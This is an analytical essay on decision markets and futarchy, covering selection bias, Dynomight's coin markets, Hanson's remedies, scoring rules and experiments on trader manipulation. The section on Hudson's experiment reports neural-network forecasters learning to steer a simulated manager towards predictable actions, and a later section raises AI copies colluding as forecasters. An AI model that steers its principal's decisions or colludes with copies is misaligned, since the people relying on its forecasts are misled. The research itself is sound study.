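*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, gave an early general statement of the problem. In its example, American voters use a market to find out whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and in each of them the choice of president does not affect whether an attack happens. The number of states of each kind is as follows.

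| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un stays in power and attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Kim stays in power and doesn't attack | 1 | 1 |
| Rebels overthrow Kim, and there is no attack | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of attack, given the winner | 1/3 | 1/4 |

An attack happens in two of the seven states, so the true risk is 2/7, or about 29 per cent, whoever the voters elect. But traders will price the risk at 33 per cent if Clinton wins and 25 per cent if Bush wins, because Bush wins more often in the states where Kim falls. Statisticians call this confounding. The election and the attack are correlated because both are linked to Kim's fate, although neither affects the other.

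A reader objected that if Kim's fate were known before the election, traders could take it into account and the gap would disappear. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when traders bet first, the confounding event happens next, and the decision comes last.

Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, made the same point in 2022 with a live market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Its prices implied an 18 per cent chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4 per cent if it didn't. A no-fly zone might have raised the risk by leading to clashes between NATO and Russian planes that then escalated. Or perhaps only unusually aggressive leaders would declare one, and they would take other dangerous steps as well. Both explanations are consistent with the prices.

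Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good an outcome you would expect on learning that each was taken, while causal decision theory ranks them by what they would cause. Critics say that a decision market follows the evidential theory whatever its traders believe. Hanson first answered that traders profit by using whichever estimate wins bets, and that the decision maker should want the same one. This doesn't answer the objection, because a bet on B settles only if the manager hires B. A trader who ignores what her choice would reveal therefore loses money, even if he thinks decisions should be based on causal estimates. Hanson's better answer, in *Decision Selection Bias*, is that the evidential and causal estimates differ only when the decision maker uses information that isn't in the price. The rest of the dispute is mostly about how often that happens.

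### The two-coin market

In June 2025 Dynomight proposed a case in which the worse option gets the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it is heads. Traders bet on each coin landing heads. When the markets close, someone flips the coin with the higher price, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund. A is one percentage point more likely to land heads, so its contract should have the higher price.

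Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this market that summer, and B's nature was due to be announced a day before the market closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in Manifold's newsletter, traders fairly quickly pushed B up to 90 per cent. Another user created derivative markets to try to correct the gap, but it remained.

A trader who buys B at a price P has a 59 per cent chance of receiving a dollar, because if B is the always-heads coin its price will rise and it will win. If B is the always-tails coin, its price should collapse after the announcement, and he should get his money back. Write c for the chance that B's market is cancelled if B proves to be tails. Then the break-even price satisfies

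P = 0.59 + 0.41 × c × P

P = 0.59 ÷ (1 − 0.41c)

| Chance of a refund if B is tails (c) | Break-even price of B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59 cents |
| 4% | 60 cents |
| 50% | 74 cents |
| 84% | 90 cents |
| 100% | $1.00 |

A refund chance of just over 4 per cent when B is tails is enough to put B's price above A's. The observed price of 90 cents implies that traders put that chance at about 84 per cent. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson analyses the same market but assumes that the wrong coin wins equally often whichever way B turns out. A price of 90 cents then implies an error rate of about 14 per cent.

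B turned out to be the always-heads coin, so nobody saw the crash that the argument predicts for the other case. The 84 per cent figure therefore comes from the formula, not from trading after bad news. Dynomight correctly predicted the direction of the price in advance, which supports the theory, but this was one play-money market, and its traders may well have known what it was meant to demonstrate.

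The market also didn't lead to a bad decision. Once everyone knows what kind of coin B is, the coin with the higher price is the right one to flip, and the procedure gives heads about 84 per cent of the time, far more often than either coin alone. Dynomight acknowledged that the closing prices reflected causes. Acting on a price quoted before the announcement would do harm, for example if a manager saw 90 against 60 and flipped B at once.

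Refunds can inflate the price of even the leading option while news is still due. At 90 cents, B was well in front, and its buyers still expected their money back if the news was bad. Some readers argued that refunds inflate only the prices of actions that are unlikely to be taken. They reasoned that a trader can safely overpay for a contract on an unpopular option, but his bet will stand if his bid puts that option in front. This is a good argument only about the final moment of trading.

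The newsletter objects that the experiment is artificial because it has three unusual features: traders knew the exact odds, the organisers had arranged to reveal the truth about one option before the close, and the market's own price determined the decision. The exact odds make the example easy to calculate but aren't needed for the bias. A scheduled announcement before a decision doesn't seem unusual, since boards wait for quarterly results and ministers wait for reports. If a manager instead makes up her own mind after the close, the bias usually gets worse, as it did with the phone call to B's employer.

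### Can a different payout remove the bias?

Dynomight also offers a theorem that no payout formula can solve the problem in a single market where the decision maker takes the action if the final price reaches a fixed threshold, and otherwise refunds all bets in full. If she takes the action, the payout can depend in any way on what the trader paid, the final price and the outcome.

Two traders might bet on a bent coin that will be flipped only if the price closes at 50 cents or more, with bets refunded otherwise. Both think the price has a 50 per cent chance of closing that high, and that the coin would then have a 70 per cent chance of heads. If the price closes lower, the first trader thinks the coin would have a 10 per cent chance of heads and the second thinks 40 per cent. Overall, the first puts the chance of heads at 40 per cent and the second at 55. But they disagree only about cases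 in which both get refunds, so any payout formula gives them the same expected pay from a given bet. They will therefore bid the same amount, and no formula can make both bid their true overall estimates.

The proof assumes that traders agree about how likely the final price is to reach the threshold, and about how the final price and the outcome are related when it does. It also assumes that the action is never taken when the price is low. Under these conditions, the full-support theorem shows that traders have no strict incentive to be honest. Neither result applies when the choice is random.

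One critic pointed out that a real decision market has no fixed threshold, because the decision maker compares the actions' prices with each other. Dynomight replied that the same proof works if the threshold varies, which seems right for any single contract. The critic's larger point was that a decision maker needs only the best action to have the highest price, not accurate estimates for every action. The theorem doesn't address that, so the argument that a market may rank actions wrongly depends on examples like the two coins.

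### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that the coin prices are biased and that following them naively would be a mistake. He replies that the bias arises only if traders set a price, information then appears, and the decision maker then uses it to choose. If nothing relevant can appear between the price and the decision, the decision reveals nothing that traders didn't know.

He says that he raised the issue in a talk in October 1999. Hanson also listed it in slides from 2002, and he proposed three remedies in work published in 2006:

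- People with access to the decision maker's information should be allowed to trade, so that what she knows gets into the price.
- She should announce the timing of the decision just before making it, so that traders need not fear that she will decide later, when she knows more.
- She can make some choices at random, since a random choice reveals nothing.

*Decision Selection Bias* adds that the decision maker should measure prices over a short, known period and pay more for information just before it, so that news comes out then and not while she is measuring. In his reply to Dynomight, Hanson says that a decision maker who doesn't know when she will want to decide should hold a new market before each possible date, with "wait to decide later" as one of the options.

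Hanson suggested a related precaution when discussing whether Tesla's board should dismiss Elon Musk. A contract on Tesla's share price "if Musk leaves" also covers cases in which he leaves because of a war or a hostile takeover. Hanson would make the contract conditional on the board approving Musk's dismissal, which the board controls. This removes the outside causes, but the vote may still reveal what the directors know, so he needs the other remedies too.

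Hanson also thinks the bias is rare. In his example, traders don't know what a company's shares would be worth if it kept its chief executive or if it dismissed him. They know only that the pair of values lies somewhere inside an oval, while the board will know the exact point when it decides. For one oval, dismissal is better on average, but the conditional prices favour keeping him. Hanson says he designed this as a worst case, and he shows other ovals in which the problem doesn't arise. These examples show that a decision maker's private information doesn't always reverse the ranking, but they give little idea of how often real boards resemble the worst case. Estimating that would require comparing prices with known effects.

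Letting insiders trade can bias the decision, because a manager who bets in her own market can choose the developer on whom her bets pay. The more she has bet, the stronger the temptation. Hanson's alternative, in which the decision maker publishes what she knows, avoids this problem when she is free to publish it.

### Random closing times

Dynomight designed a second coin case so that the bias would last until the market closes. Each day someone draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes at once. If it is 2, everyone learns what kind of coin B is. Otherwise nothing happens. The closing and the announcement are equally likely to come first.

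If the market closes before the announcement, B is ahead and its contract pays a dollar 59 per cent of the time. If the announcement comes first, the buyer gets a dollar if B is heads and a refund if it is tails. The break-even price is 74 cents, the same as in the first case with c at 50 per cent. So half the time the market closes with B at 74 cents and A at 60, and someone flips B even though it is the worse coin.

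The mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the loss can be larger with other numbers. If B had only a 45 per cent chance of being the always-heads coin, it would still trade at about 62 cents and beat A, and the chance of heads would be 15 points lower whenever the closing came first.

Hanson proposes splitting the decision up by date. In a market held just before today's decision, a bet on B counts only if B is chosen today, before any further news, so B is worth 59 cents and A 60. The third contract, on waiting, is worth about 72 cents, because there is an even chance of learning B's nature before the closing forces a choice. Waiting is therefore correctly priced highest, and if the closing comes first, A is priced above B. This solution works here as long as the decision maker can hold a market at every point where she might have to decide. That condition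 is hard to meet, because thirty daily markets split traders' money and attention thirty ways, and nearly all of the bets on A and B end in refunds.

### Information that traders keep to themselves

The remedies are less convincing when the new information comes from the traders themselves. Markets are useful largely because different people know different things, and each trader bets before seeing what the others know. In Dynomight's example, a coin will be flipped only if the market price ends above 50 cents. Someone who thinks the coin has a 40 per cent chance of heads should bid more than 40 cents on heads, because if the price ends that high, other people have probably learned something that makes heads more likely.

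An invented example shows why fixing the timing and letting insiders trade may not be enough. Coin A again lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Two traders each hold a private card that is equally likely to be good or bad. Coin B always lands heads if both cards are good, half the time if only one is, and never if neither is. Everyone knows when the market will close, and the closing price determines which coin is chosen.

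The first trader has a good card, so he thinks B has a 75 per cent chance of landing heads. If he expects the second trader to correct the price when her card is bad, his bet will count only if her card is good, and then B is certain to land heads. So he is willing to bid above 75, say up to 90. If the second trader's card is bad, she can infer from his bid that his card is good, so she knows that B's chance is 50 per cent and A is better.

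If she corrects the price to 50, the market chooses A and she earns nothing. If she stops at 61, the market chooses B, her sales count, and she expects to make about $49 under the logarithmic rule with b set to $100. Selection bias and steering reinforce each other here, because the first trader's inflated bid gives her a chance to profit, but only if she leaves the worse coin with the higher price.

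He might foresee this and bid less, and a later trader with the same information might correct her, so the outcome depends on what the traders expect of one another. Paying more for early information would help by encouraging both of them to trade while others still had time to respond. But Hanson's argument needs the closing price to reflect everything traders know, and no announcement about timing can guarantee that. He concedes that theory can't fully settle the question and says he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

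### Is futarchy parasitic?

A January 2026 essay on LessWrong argues that this problem is severe enough to defeat futarchy altogether. In earlier examples, the confounding came from an outside event, such as a trick coin or a coup, and Hanson could answer that putting the market in charge would remove it. The essay claims that traders create the confounding themselves.

Its main example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would waste money, but traders may believe that the market would approve something so frivolous only if the economy were strong. Approval would then be good news about the economy, so the price of the "if approved" welfare contract would rise and the proposal would pass. The same reasoning works against a useful economic stimulus, because approving one suggests that a crisis is coming.

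For example, suppose national welfare will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, the two are equally likely, and the bull would lower welfare by 5 in either case. Suppose also that the market approves the bull 80 per cent of the time when good times are coming and 20 per cent when bad times are coming.

| Expected welfare | If approved | If rejected |
|---|---|---|
| What each choice would cause | 70 | 75 |
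| What traders would pay | 85 | 60 |
| What traders would pay if 5 per cent of approvals were reversed at random | 85 | 61 |

The approval contract costs 25 points more, although the bull does harm. With these values, the bull would win once the approval rate passed 55 per cent in good times and fell below 45 per cent in bad times. The last row covers Hanson's 5 per cent of random rejections, which he expected to give good estimates of what happens without a change. The estimate barely moves, because most rejections still happen for the usual reasons. A commenter on his post pointed out that the bets would have to settle only on the random rejections.

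The essay calls futarchy parasitic because traders gain from this arrangement while the organisation loses. Someone with private information about the economy would otherwise have to bet on both contracts, one of which would be refunded. If approval coincides with a strong economy, they can put all their money on one contract. Traders therefore have no reason to abandon the arrangement, even if it began as a superstition.

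The argument is strongest where a proposal has a small effect on a large and uncertain total, such as one statue's effect on national welfare. But it doesn't show that futarchy is bound to fail, as the essay claims it does. The model assumes that approval goes with good times, without deriving this from how people trade. Suppose nobody has private news about the economy, and the rejection contract trades at 60 instead of its true value of 75 only because of the superstition, while approval trades at its true value of 70. A trader could buy rejection until its price passed 70. The market would then reject the bull, and he would hold contracts worth 75 for which he had paid between 60 and 71. He would profit from correcting the mistake through the same incentive that rewards steering in the hiring example.

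The convention can survive if traders do have private news about the economy, since a price movement might then reflect that news. The organisation could reduce this effect by also running an ordinary market on the economy, which would reveal much of the news before the decision. According to the essay, the bias also shrinks when everyone knows how the economy is doing. People could still disagree about whether a particular policy would help the economy, so a market could be useful even then, contrary to the essay's claim that it would hardly be needed.

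### Settling bets only on random choices

A more thorough remedy is to cancel every bet unless the decision maker chose at random. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a LessWrong post (EDT is evidential decision theory), defends a version in which the market is cancelled 99.9 per cent of the time and the decision maker acts at random the other 0.1 per cent. Bets then count only when her choice reveals nothing about the world, so traders have no reason to price in what a deliberate choice would reveal. The scaled payments from the previous section also remove the bias.

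The obvious objection is that traders lose 99.9 per cent of their expected profit. Defenders propose making the payments a thousand times larger and insuring against the rare occasions when they fall due. Alternatively, an organisation with a thousand questions could open a market on each and announce that it will cancel all but one, drawn at random. Traders could then use the same money in every market, and the sponsor would know that it would pay out on exactly one.

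The 2026 essay also objects that a contractor who wants the job could push up his own price at little risk, because his bets almost never count. This is fair if payments stay at their ordinary size. If they are a thousand times larger, he can expect to lose as much as in an ordinary market, and so can the traders who bet against him if they are wrong. The scheme then works only if traders can cover losses a thousand times the usual size and the decision maker will honour a random choice that goes against the price. A company that makes many small decisions might meet both conditions. For a one-off choice such as electing a president, choosing at random is not realistic, and what people learn between the last trade and the vote can still influence the choice.

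## Can honest advice be bought without choosing at random?

A manager who refuses to choose at random can't run a decision market that gives traders a strict incentive to be honest about every action, but she can change what she pays for. She could ask for a recommendation instead of a forecast for each action, score forecasters against each other, or pay for forecasts of something she will observe no matter whom she hires.

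### Buying a recommendation

Chen and colleagues propose that she ask a single expert whom to hire and promise him a percentage of the profit. He earns more when she does, so he recommends the developer he thinks is best. She can follow his advice every time, because she isn't paying for any forecast about the other developer.

A fixed percentage doesn't tell her how well the expert expects the project to go. She can learn this by selling him shares in it. Suppose each share pays one dollar if the project finishes on time, the first costs almost nothing, and each further share costs half a cent more than the one before. As in the hiring example, the expert believes the chances of this are 70 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B.

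| What the expert does | Shares | Total price | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends B and buys until a share costs 80 cents | 160 | $64 | +$64 |
| Recommends B and buys until a share costs 90 cents | 180 | $81 | +$63 |
| Recommends A and buys until a share costs 70 cents | 140 | $49 | +$49 |

He earns the most by recommending B and stopping at 80 cents, so she can learn what he believes from the price at which he stops. This is Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule, with the payments multiplied by 100.

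Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, call a rule proper if the expert can do no better than to recommend the best action and forecast its result honestly. They prove that, apart from some edge cases, every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares:

pay = number of shares × value of the outcome to the manager − price of the shares

The expert's forecast determines how many shares he buys. He can't buy a negative number, the price list can't depend on which action he recommends, and each additional share must cost at least as much as the one before.

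Paying the expert in shares gets him to reveal the best action and its expected value, and no proper rule can strictly reward him for revealing more about the outcome. Suppose developer A would certainly earn the company $50,000, while developer B is equally likely to earn it nothing or $100,000, so both average $50,000. If the rule paid more for a correct forecast of A than of B, the expert would still recommend A if its profit were slightly lower, say $49,000, even though B would then be the better choice. An honest expert's expected pay can therefore depend only on the average profit.

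He therefore loses nothing by misdescribing the spread of possible profits, as long as he gets the average right. Expected pay for an honest report is the same for all sets of probabilities with the same average, and a false report can never earn more. For any fixed report, his expected pay changes in a straight line as the true probabilities change, and it equals honest pay at the point where the report is true. If it fell below honest pay on one side of that point, it would rise above it on the other, so it must equal honest pay for every set of probabilities with that average. A manager who rewarded the full forecast anyway would bring back the lone expert's bias towards predictable projects.

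According to Chen and colleagues, a payment rule that always draws out the manager's favourite action exists if and only if some convex function ranks the possible results as she does. This means that she never prefers a coin toss between two developers to the better of the two. A manager who cares about average profit meets the condition, but one who would rather toss a coin to be fair does not.

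The expert can also allow for news that arrives after he reports. In the earlier example, the manager phoned B's last employer after trading closed, which distorted B's price. Oesterheld and Conitzer let the expert recommend an action for each possible result of the call, such as B after a good reference and A after a bad one. For each result, he buys shares that pay only if it occurs, so the call no longer distorts his advice.

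### What the shares must measure

The expert tries to maximise whatever the shares pay, so the manager must be able to put a number on how good the outcome was. This is easy if she cares only about the deadline or about profit. If she also cares whether the software works and whether the team can work with the new developer, a share that pays only for punctuality will get her a punctual developer who may write bad software and get on badly with the team. She can wait and value only the outcome that occurs, but the expert must be able to predict how she will value it.

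Hudson objects that people often can't state precisely what they want, and that the scheme can fail if the outcome changes the manager's preferences or her ability to report honestly. For example, an expert might recommend a project that the manager will be too embarrassed to call a failure.

The scheme is more awkward with several experts. In one version from Oesterheld and Conitzer, each expert reports his evidence and recommends an action for every combination of evidence the others might hold. The manager looks up each expert's recommendation for the evidence the others reported, follows the majority, and pays each expert in shares. Each expert then does best by being honest if the others are honest. But with ten experts, each holding one of two possible pieces of evidence, each expert would have to supply 512 recommendations.

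Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that if an expert's evidence could point to any conclusion, every truthful scheme must pay him by a proper rule, and therefore in shares. No expert can then profit from the project's failure, which rules out the short sales that the trader in the hiring example used to push down B's price.

It also rules out one of the attractions of a market, which is that experts are paid for how far they move the manager's beliefs. Two pieces of evidence that leave an expert with the same forecasts must earn him the same expected pay, even if only one changes her decision. In the table above, an expert who knows only the market's existing 80 per cent forecast for B also expects to make $64. The only way round this seems to be to set each expert's payments in proportion to what the manager would have paid in advance to learn his evidence.

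### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's scheme still requires a forecast for every action, but from at least two forecasters. Each receives their own score minus the average of the others' scores, so the payments sum to zero. Under what Hudson calls the optimistic-max rule, the manager believes the most favourable forecast she has received for each action, then takes the action that looks best.

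The lone expert in the earlier example knew that one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and gained by understating the better one's chances. In a variation with two forecasters, Ruth and Sam, both know the true chances and Sam is honest.

| What Ruth does | Action taken | Ruth's expected score | Sam's expected score | Ruth's expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 50% and 25% | Better | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
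| Runs the better action down to 20% | Better | −0.92 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| Talks the worse action up to 51% | Worse | −0.70 | −0.56 | −0.14 |

Understating the better action's chances fails because the manager believes Sam's 50 per cent. Overstating the worse action's chances does persuade the manager to choose it, and its outcome is easier to predict. But this also raises Sam's score, and he has forecast that action more accurately.

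If both forecasters understate the better action at 20 per cent, the manager takes the worse one and each earns zero. Either could then switch to the honest 50 per cent, and the manager would take the better action and the honest forecaster would win 0.22 from the other. Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters, the manager takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports from which nobody gains by deviating alone, and everyone is honest about that action. Hudson also proves that no symmetric scoring rule can achieve this unless the payments sum to a constant.

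Like a market scoring rule, the scheme subtracts another forecast's score. But Sam knows as much as Ruth, so she has no badly wrong forecast to profit from.

The guarantee is weaker for the actions the manager doesn't take, because Ruth has no reason to lie about them but no strict reason to be honest either. But her forecasts can't be too far off. If she gave the worse action less than about an 8 per cent chance, Sam could claim slightly more than 50 per cent for it, get the manager to take it, and outscore her. Any forecast between 8 and 50 per cent is safe from this. Under the quadratic rule even a forecast of zero is safe, because zero is as far from the true 25 per cent as 50 is.

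A manager who wants reliable forecasts for several actions can choose at random among them. With Hudson's payments, she needs to randomize only among the actions she would be willing to take if she knew the truth, so she never has to give a dangerous product a chance of being launched. This improves on the market version, which requires every action to have some chance of being chosen.

### Hudson's experiment

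Hudson tested the scheme on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated manager with randomly generated preferences interpreted the forecasts optimistically and was more likely to take actions that looked better. Hudson's training method took account of how each forecast changed the manager's choice, which gave the forecasting networks an incentive to steer that choice.

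Hudson trained some networks on their own scores. They became the most accurate about whichever action the manager took, because they steered her towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first, then fell sharply, and the manager's results stopped improving. With zero-sum payments, accuracy rose on both measures and the manager's results kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson retrained networks that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of the same network reduced the steering faster, and by more, than removing the motive to steer did.

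The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used a quadratic score or added more forecasters. But the experiment tested the theorem only under favourable conditions. The competing forecasters were versions of one network, so they had nearly the same knowledge. The manager's choice was also partly random, so the experiment didn't test the theorem's main attraction, which is that she can always take the best action.

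### When forecasters know different things

Hudson assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In that case, one honest forecaster could tell the manager as much as all of them. But people usually consult several experts because the experts know different things, and when they do, an expert may again gain by steering the manager's decision.

Suppose Ruth has good news about developer A and puts A's chance at 79 per cent, while Sam hasn't heard the news and says 60. Both say 80 for B. If Ruth is honest, the manager hires B and Ruth earns nothing. If she raises A to 81, the manager hires A, and with b at $100 Ruth expects to win about $8 from Sam. She expects to profit from the same lie whenever she believes A's chance is above about 71 per cent, so the manager could hire a developer whose chance is almost nine points lower than B's.

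The optimistic rule also makes the manager ignore warnings. Suppose both forecasters give A a 75 per cent chance, but Ruth knows that B's chance is only 40 per cent and Sam still says 80. The manager believes Sam and hires B. If the manager averaged the forecasts instead, she would hire A after an honest report from Ruth, but Ruth would earn nothing. Ruth would do better to say 71 per cent for B, which would put B just ahead on average. The manager would then hire B, and Ruth would win about $17.50 from Sam.

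Hudson leaves the case of different information to future work and considers it less worrying when one AI model supplies both forecasts. Copying a forecaster is the easiest way to get two with the same knowledge, but copies are also the most likely to act together. This makes the other assumption, that forecasters don't collude, harder to defend. Ruth and Sam's joint pay is always zero, so together they neither gain nor lose money by colluding. They stay honest because either could win money by breaking the agreement. That protection may disappear if an outsider pays both of them to favour one action, or if they are copies of a program that always gives the same answer.

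### Forecasting a stand-in for the outcome

The manager can also pay traders to forecast something other than the project's success. Suppose she gives each developer a coding test, keeps the results sealed until trading closes, and lets traders bet on them. The bets are settled regardless of whom she hires, so a trader who pushes the forecast for B's score below his own estimate loses money on average even if A gets the job. Decision selection bias also disappears, because no bet depends on her choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) calls such a substitute a proxy. In the paper's basic version, the proxy is a private signal that the decision maker already has.

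In their model, a signal is favourable two thirds of the time if the action would succeed and one third of the time if it would fail. Suppose the chances start out even, and a trader has one favourable signal about A. He now thinks A has a 67 per cent chance of finishing on time. The chance that A also passed the manager's test is

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or about 56 per cent

so 56 per cent is his honest forecast. Wang and Pfeiffer's own worked example has him report 67, which under their assumptions is the chance that the action succeeds, not the chance that the decision maker's signal is favourable.

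The manager knows how reliable the test is, so she can work backwards from 56 to 67 per cent and then take her own test result into account. If A failed the test, A's chance falls to 50 per cent, and she hires B if B also stands at 67 per cent and she has no test result for B.

The incentive is weaker than in a market on the project itself. With b at $100, the trader expects to earn 62 cents for moving the forecast of the test from 50 to 56 per cent, compared with $5.66 for moving a forecast of punctuality from 50 to 67 per cent. The manager could make up the difference by increasing b about ninefold, but her possible loss would increase by the same factor.

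The proxy is sound only if the test is related to how the developers would perform and the manager knows how closely. Traders' evidence must also be related to the test result only through the developers' true quality. Suppose B is charming, and everyone knows that the manager is easily charmed. If the proxy is her impression from an interview, traders will earn money by predicting that she will like B, whether or not B is any good. She must also report the proxy truthfully, even though a false report might save her money.

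In Wang and Pfeiffer's model, the manager has a signal about only one developer. If traders knew that she had tested only A, they would have no strict reason to be honest about B. So unless she has a signal on every developer, traders must be unsure which one she has tested, and chance enters through the choice of whom to test instead of whom to hire.

If the decision maker has no signal of her own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest paying one expert a share of the profit for his signal and having everyone else forecast it. She could instead ask two experts for their signals and reward them for agreeing. To stop them from always giving the same answer, she would also use their reports on earlier, similar questions to penalise agreement that doesn't depend on their signals. Whoever supplies the proxy signal must not trade or collude with traders.

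Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the basic version with three learning programs as traders and another as the decision maker, which chose between two actions. After about 5 million rounds, its choices were as good as those of a program that saw all the signals. The programs only had to learn a fixed relationship between signals and success, and they had millions of rounds to do it. A manager hiring one developer has no such record to learn from. Wang and Pfeiffer leave tests with people to later work.

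### Letting a later trader settle the bets

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that needs neither an outcome nor a test. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last forecast is used in place of the true outcome, and earlier traders receive more if they moved the forecast towards it. With b at $100, a trader who raises B from 50 to 70 per cent earns about $25 if the last forecast is 90 per cent and loses about $9 if it is 50. The last few traders receive a flat fee, because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final trader.

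No payment depends on what the manager does, so in principle she could run such a market on each developer and pay for forecasts about the one she turns down. She could also ask directly what effect hiring each developer would have. Srinivasan and colleagues give the effects of policies as an example of a question whose answer nobody can check.

Honesty is provably an equilibrium in a self-resolving market, meaning that a trader who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. The proof assumes that traders are rational and risk neutral, that each trades once, that they start from the same beliefs and know this, and that their evidence is independent given the truth. Ordinary prediction markets need similar assumptions to guarantee honesty, but they settle on an actual outcome, so traders who make the same mistake can lose money. In a self-resolving market, if everyone expects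 later traders to overrate B, traders profit by overrating B too.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, doubts that markets settled at their own final prices will work, because no underlying value anchors those prices. It describes a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which the organisers settled this way because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly, but the review doesn't count this as support, since the traders had expected real results to decide their pay.

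The designs differ in what the manager must have and in what she must be able to assume about her advisers.

| Design | What the manager needs | What must be true of the advisers | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares for a recommendation | A number for how good the outcome was | No outside stake; if there are several, the same starting beliefs | The best action and its expected value |
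| Zero-sum scoring | Two or more forecasters and an observed outcome | They know the same things and don't collude | An honest forecast for the best action, and loose limits on errors about the rest |
| Proxy forecasting | A truthful signal of known reliability | Their evidence is independent of the signal, and they don't collude with whoever supplies it | Forecasts for every action the signal might cover |
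| Self-resolving market | A large pool of informed traders, but no outcome | The same starting beliefs, independent evidence, and trust that others are honest | Forecasts for any action, including those she doesn't take |

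## What happens when people run decision markets?

A neutral trader can profit by misleading the manager, but few researchers have checked whether people do this. The most direct test is a pair of online experiments by Teschner and colleagues. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments.

### One trader and two urns

A computer program took the manager's place. It had to choose one of two urns and draw a ball, and it succeeded if the ball was black. Each urn held 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. The program had no access to the counts, so it ran a market on each urn under the logarithmic rule and treated the final price as the chance of drawing a black ball.

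The traders knew how many black balls each urn held. Their screens showed the expected payout in each market, and they could trade as often as they liked. Teschner and colleagues excluded the nearly half of applicants who failed a test on the rules. Starting prices varied between rounds, so in about half of the rounds a trader could expect to earn more if the program chose the worse urn. On average, manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty.

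Each person traded alone for eight rounds under one of four decision rules.

| How the program chose | Traders | Worse urn ended with the higher price | Program chose the worse urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | No choice to make |
| Tossed a coin | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Favoured the higher price, more strongly when the gap was larger | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always took the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

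Under the first two rules, prices had no effect on which bets counted, so nobody had a reason to lie. Under the other two, prices were less accurate in the rounds where traders could earn more by lying. In those rounds, the combined error on the two urns was almost 6 points larger than the roughly 34 points when the program drew from both. In the rounds where honesty was most profitable, the four groups did equally well. Steering therefore explains the errors better than confusion does, because traders confused by a complicated rule would have made more mistakes in every round.

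The effect was small, with a Cohen's d (the difference between groups in standard deviations) of 0.24 to 0.33. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The effect is also less certain than the paper's tables suggest. The extra error is a little over twice its standard error, which normally corresponds to significance at the 5 per cent level, not the 1 per cent level that the paper reports.

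Always choosing the urn with the higher price led to the worse urn in 21.8 per cent of cases, compared with 17.4 per cent when traders had no decision to influence. The 21.8 per cent includes rounds in which traders could not gain by lying. In the rounds where they could, the paper's regression implies that the worse urn had the higher price about 27 per cent of the time, compared with about 19 per cent without a decision.

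Most of the errors came from carelessness, not from attempts to steer the decision. Traders left the worse urn with the higher price about one time in six even when they knew everything about the urns and had no reason to lie. A manager who relied on these traders would have lost more from their careless errors than from their attempts to mislead.

Low stakes may explain why people didn't lie more. Participants earned an average of $2.49 for about 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 50 cents over the whole session, so a successful lie in one round was probably worth only a few cents. Teschner and colleagues argue that this was a competitive wage on Mechanical Turk and that earlier studies there gave results similar to those of better-paid laboratory experiments. They also report that they were tempted to trade honestly in their own trial runs, even though they knew how to manipulate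 the market. They think most traders have a strong habit of pushing the price towards what they believe.

### Adding a second trader

In the second experiment, two people traded in the same markets with a time limit, which was two minutes in most rounds. Teschner and colleagues kept only two decision rules, the coin toss (92 people) and always taking the higher price (94 people). This time prices were no less accurate under the higher-price rule than under the coin toss, even in rounds where traders could profit by lying. They conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation by making it risky.

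The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Following prices reduced error by an estimated 0.6 points, but the standard error was 5 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of 10 points to an increase of 9. That range includes the increase of almost 6 points seen with a lone trader. The second experiment didn't find steering, but it had only 283 pairs of markets in which traders could gain by lying, compared with 1,548 in the first, and was too small to rule out as much steering as the first had found.

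There is some field evidence that people with more at stake exploit a deadline. Teschner and colleagues mention the American Civics Exchange, where people traded on political outcomes for cash prizes. The exchange froze its market once a month and awarded prizes based on the prices at that moment. In the first month, traders moved prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond, so the exchange switched to a random, unannounced closing time. It wasn't a decision market, but its traders also gained from a false closing price. A random close makes this manipulation harder, although in Dynomight's second coin example it also let the worse coin win.

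### Testing random choice

Teschner and colleagues also conclude that choosing at random doesn't reduce manipulation and leads to worse decisions. The 40.2 per cent error rate reflects how much randomness they used. Judging by their figures, the program chose the urn with the higher price only about two times in three. If it had done so 19 times in 20, with the same prices, it would have chosen wrongly about 24 per cent of the time.

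Their finding that manipulation persisted is not much of a test of the theorem of Chen and colleagues, which depends on scaled pay. In the experiment, the market on the chosen urn paid out as usual and the other was void, and the paper describes no scaling. Without scaling, traders can still profit by steering the decision, as in the hiring example, so similar errors under the two rules are roughly what one would expect.

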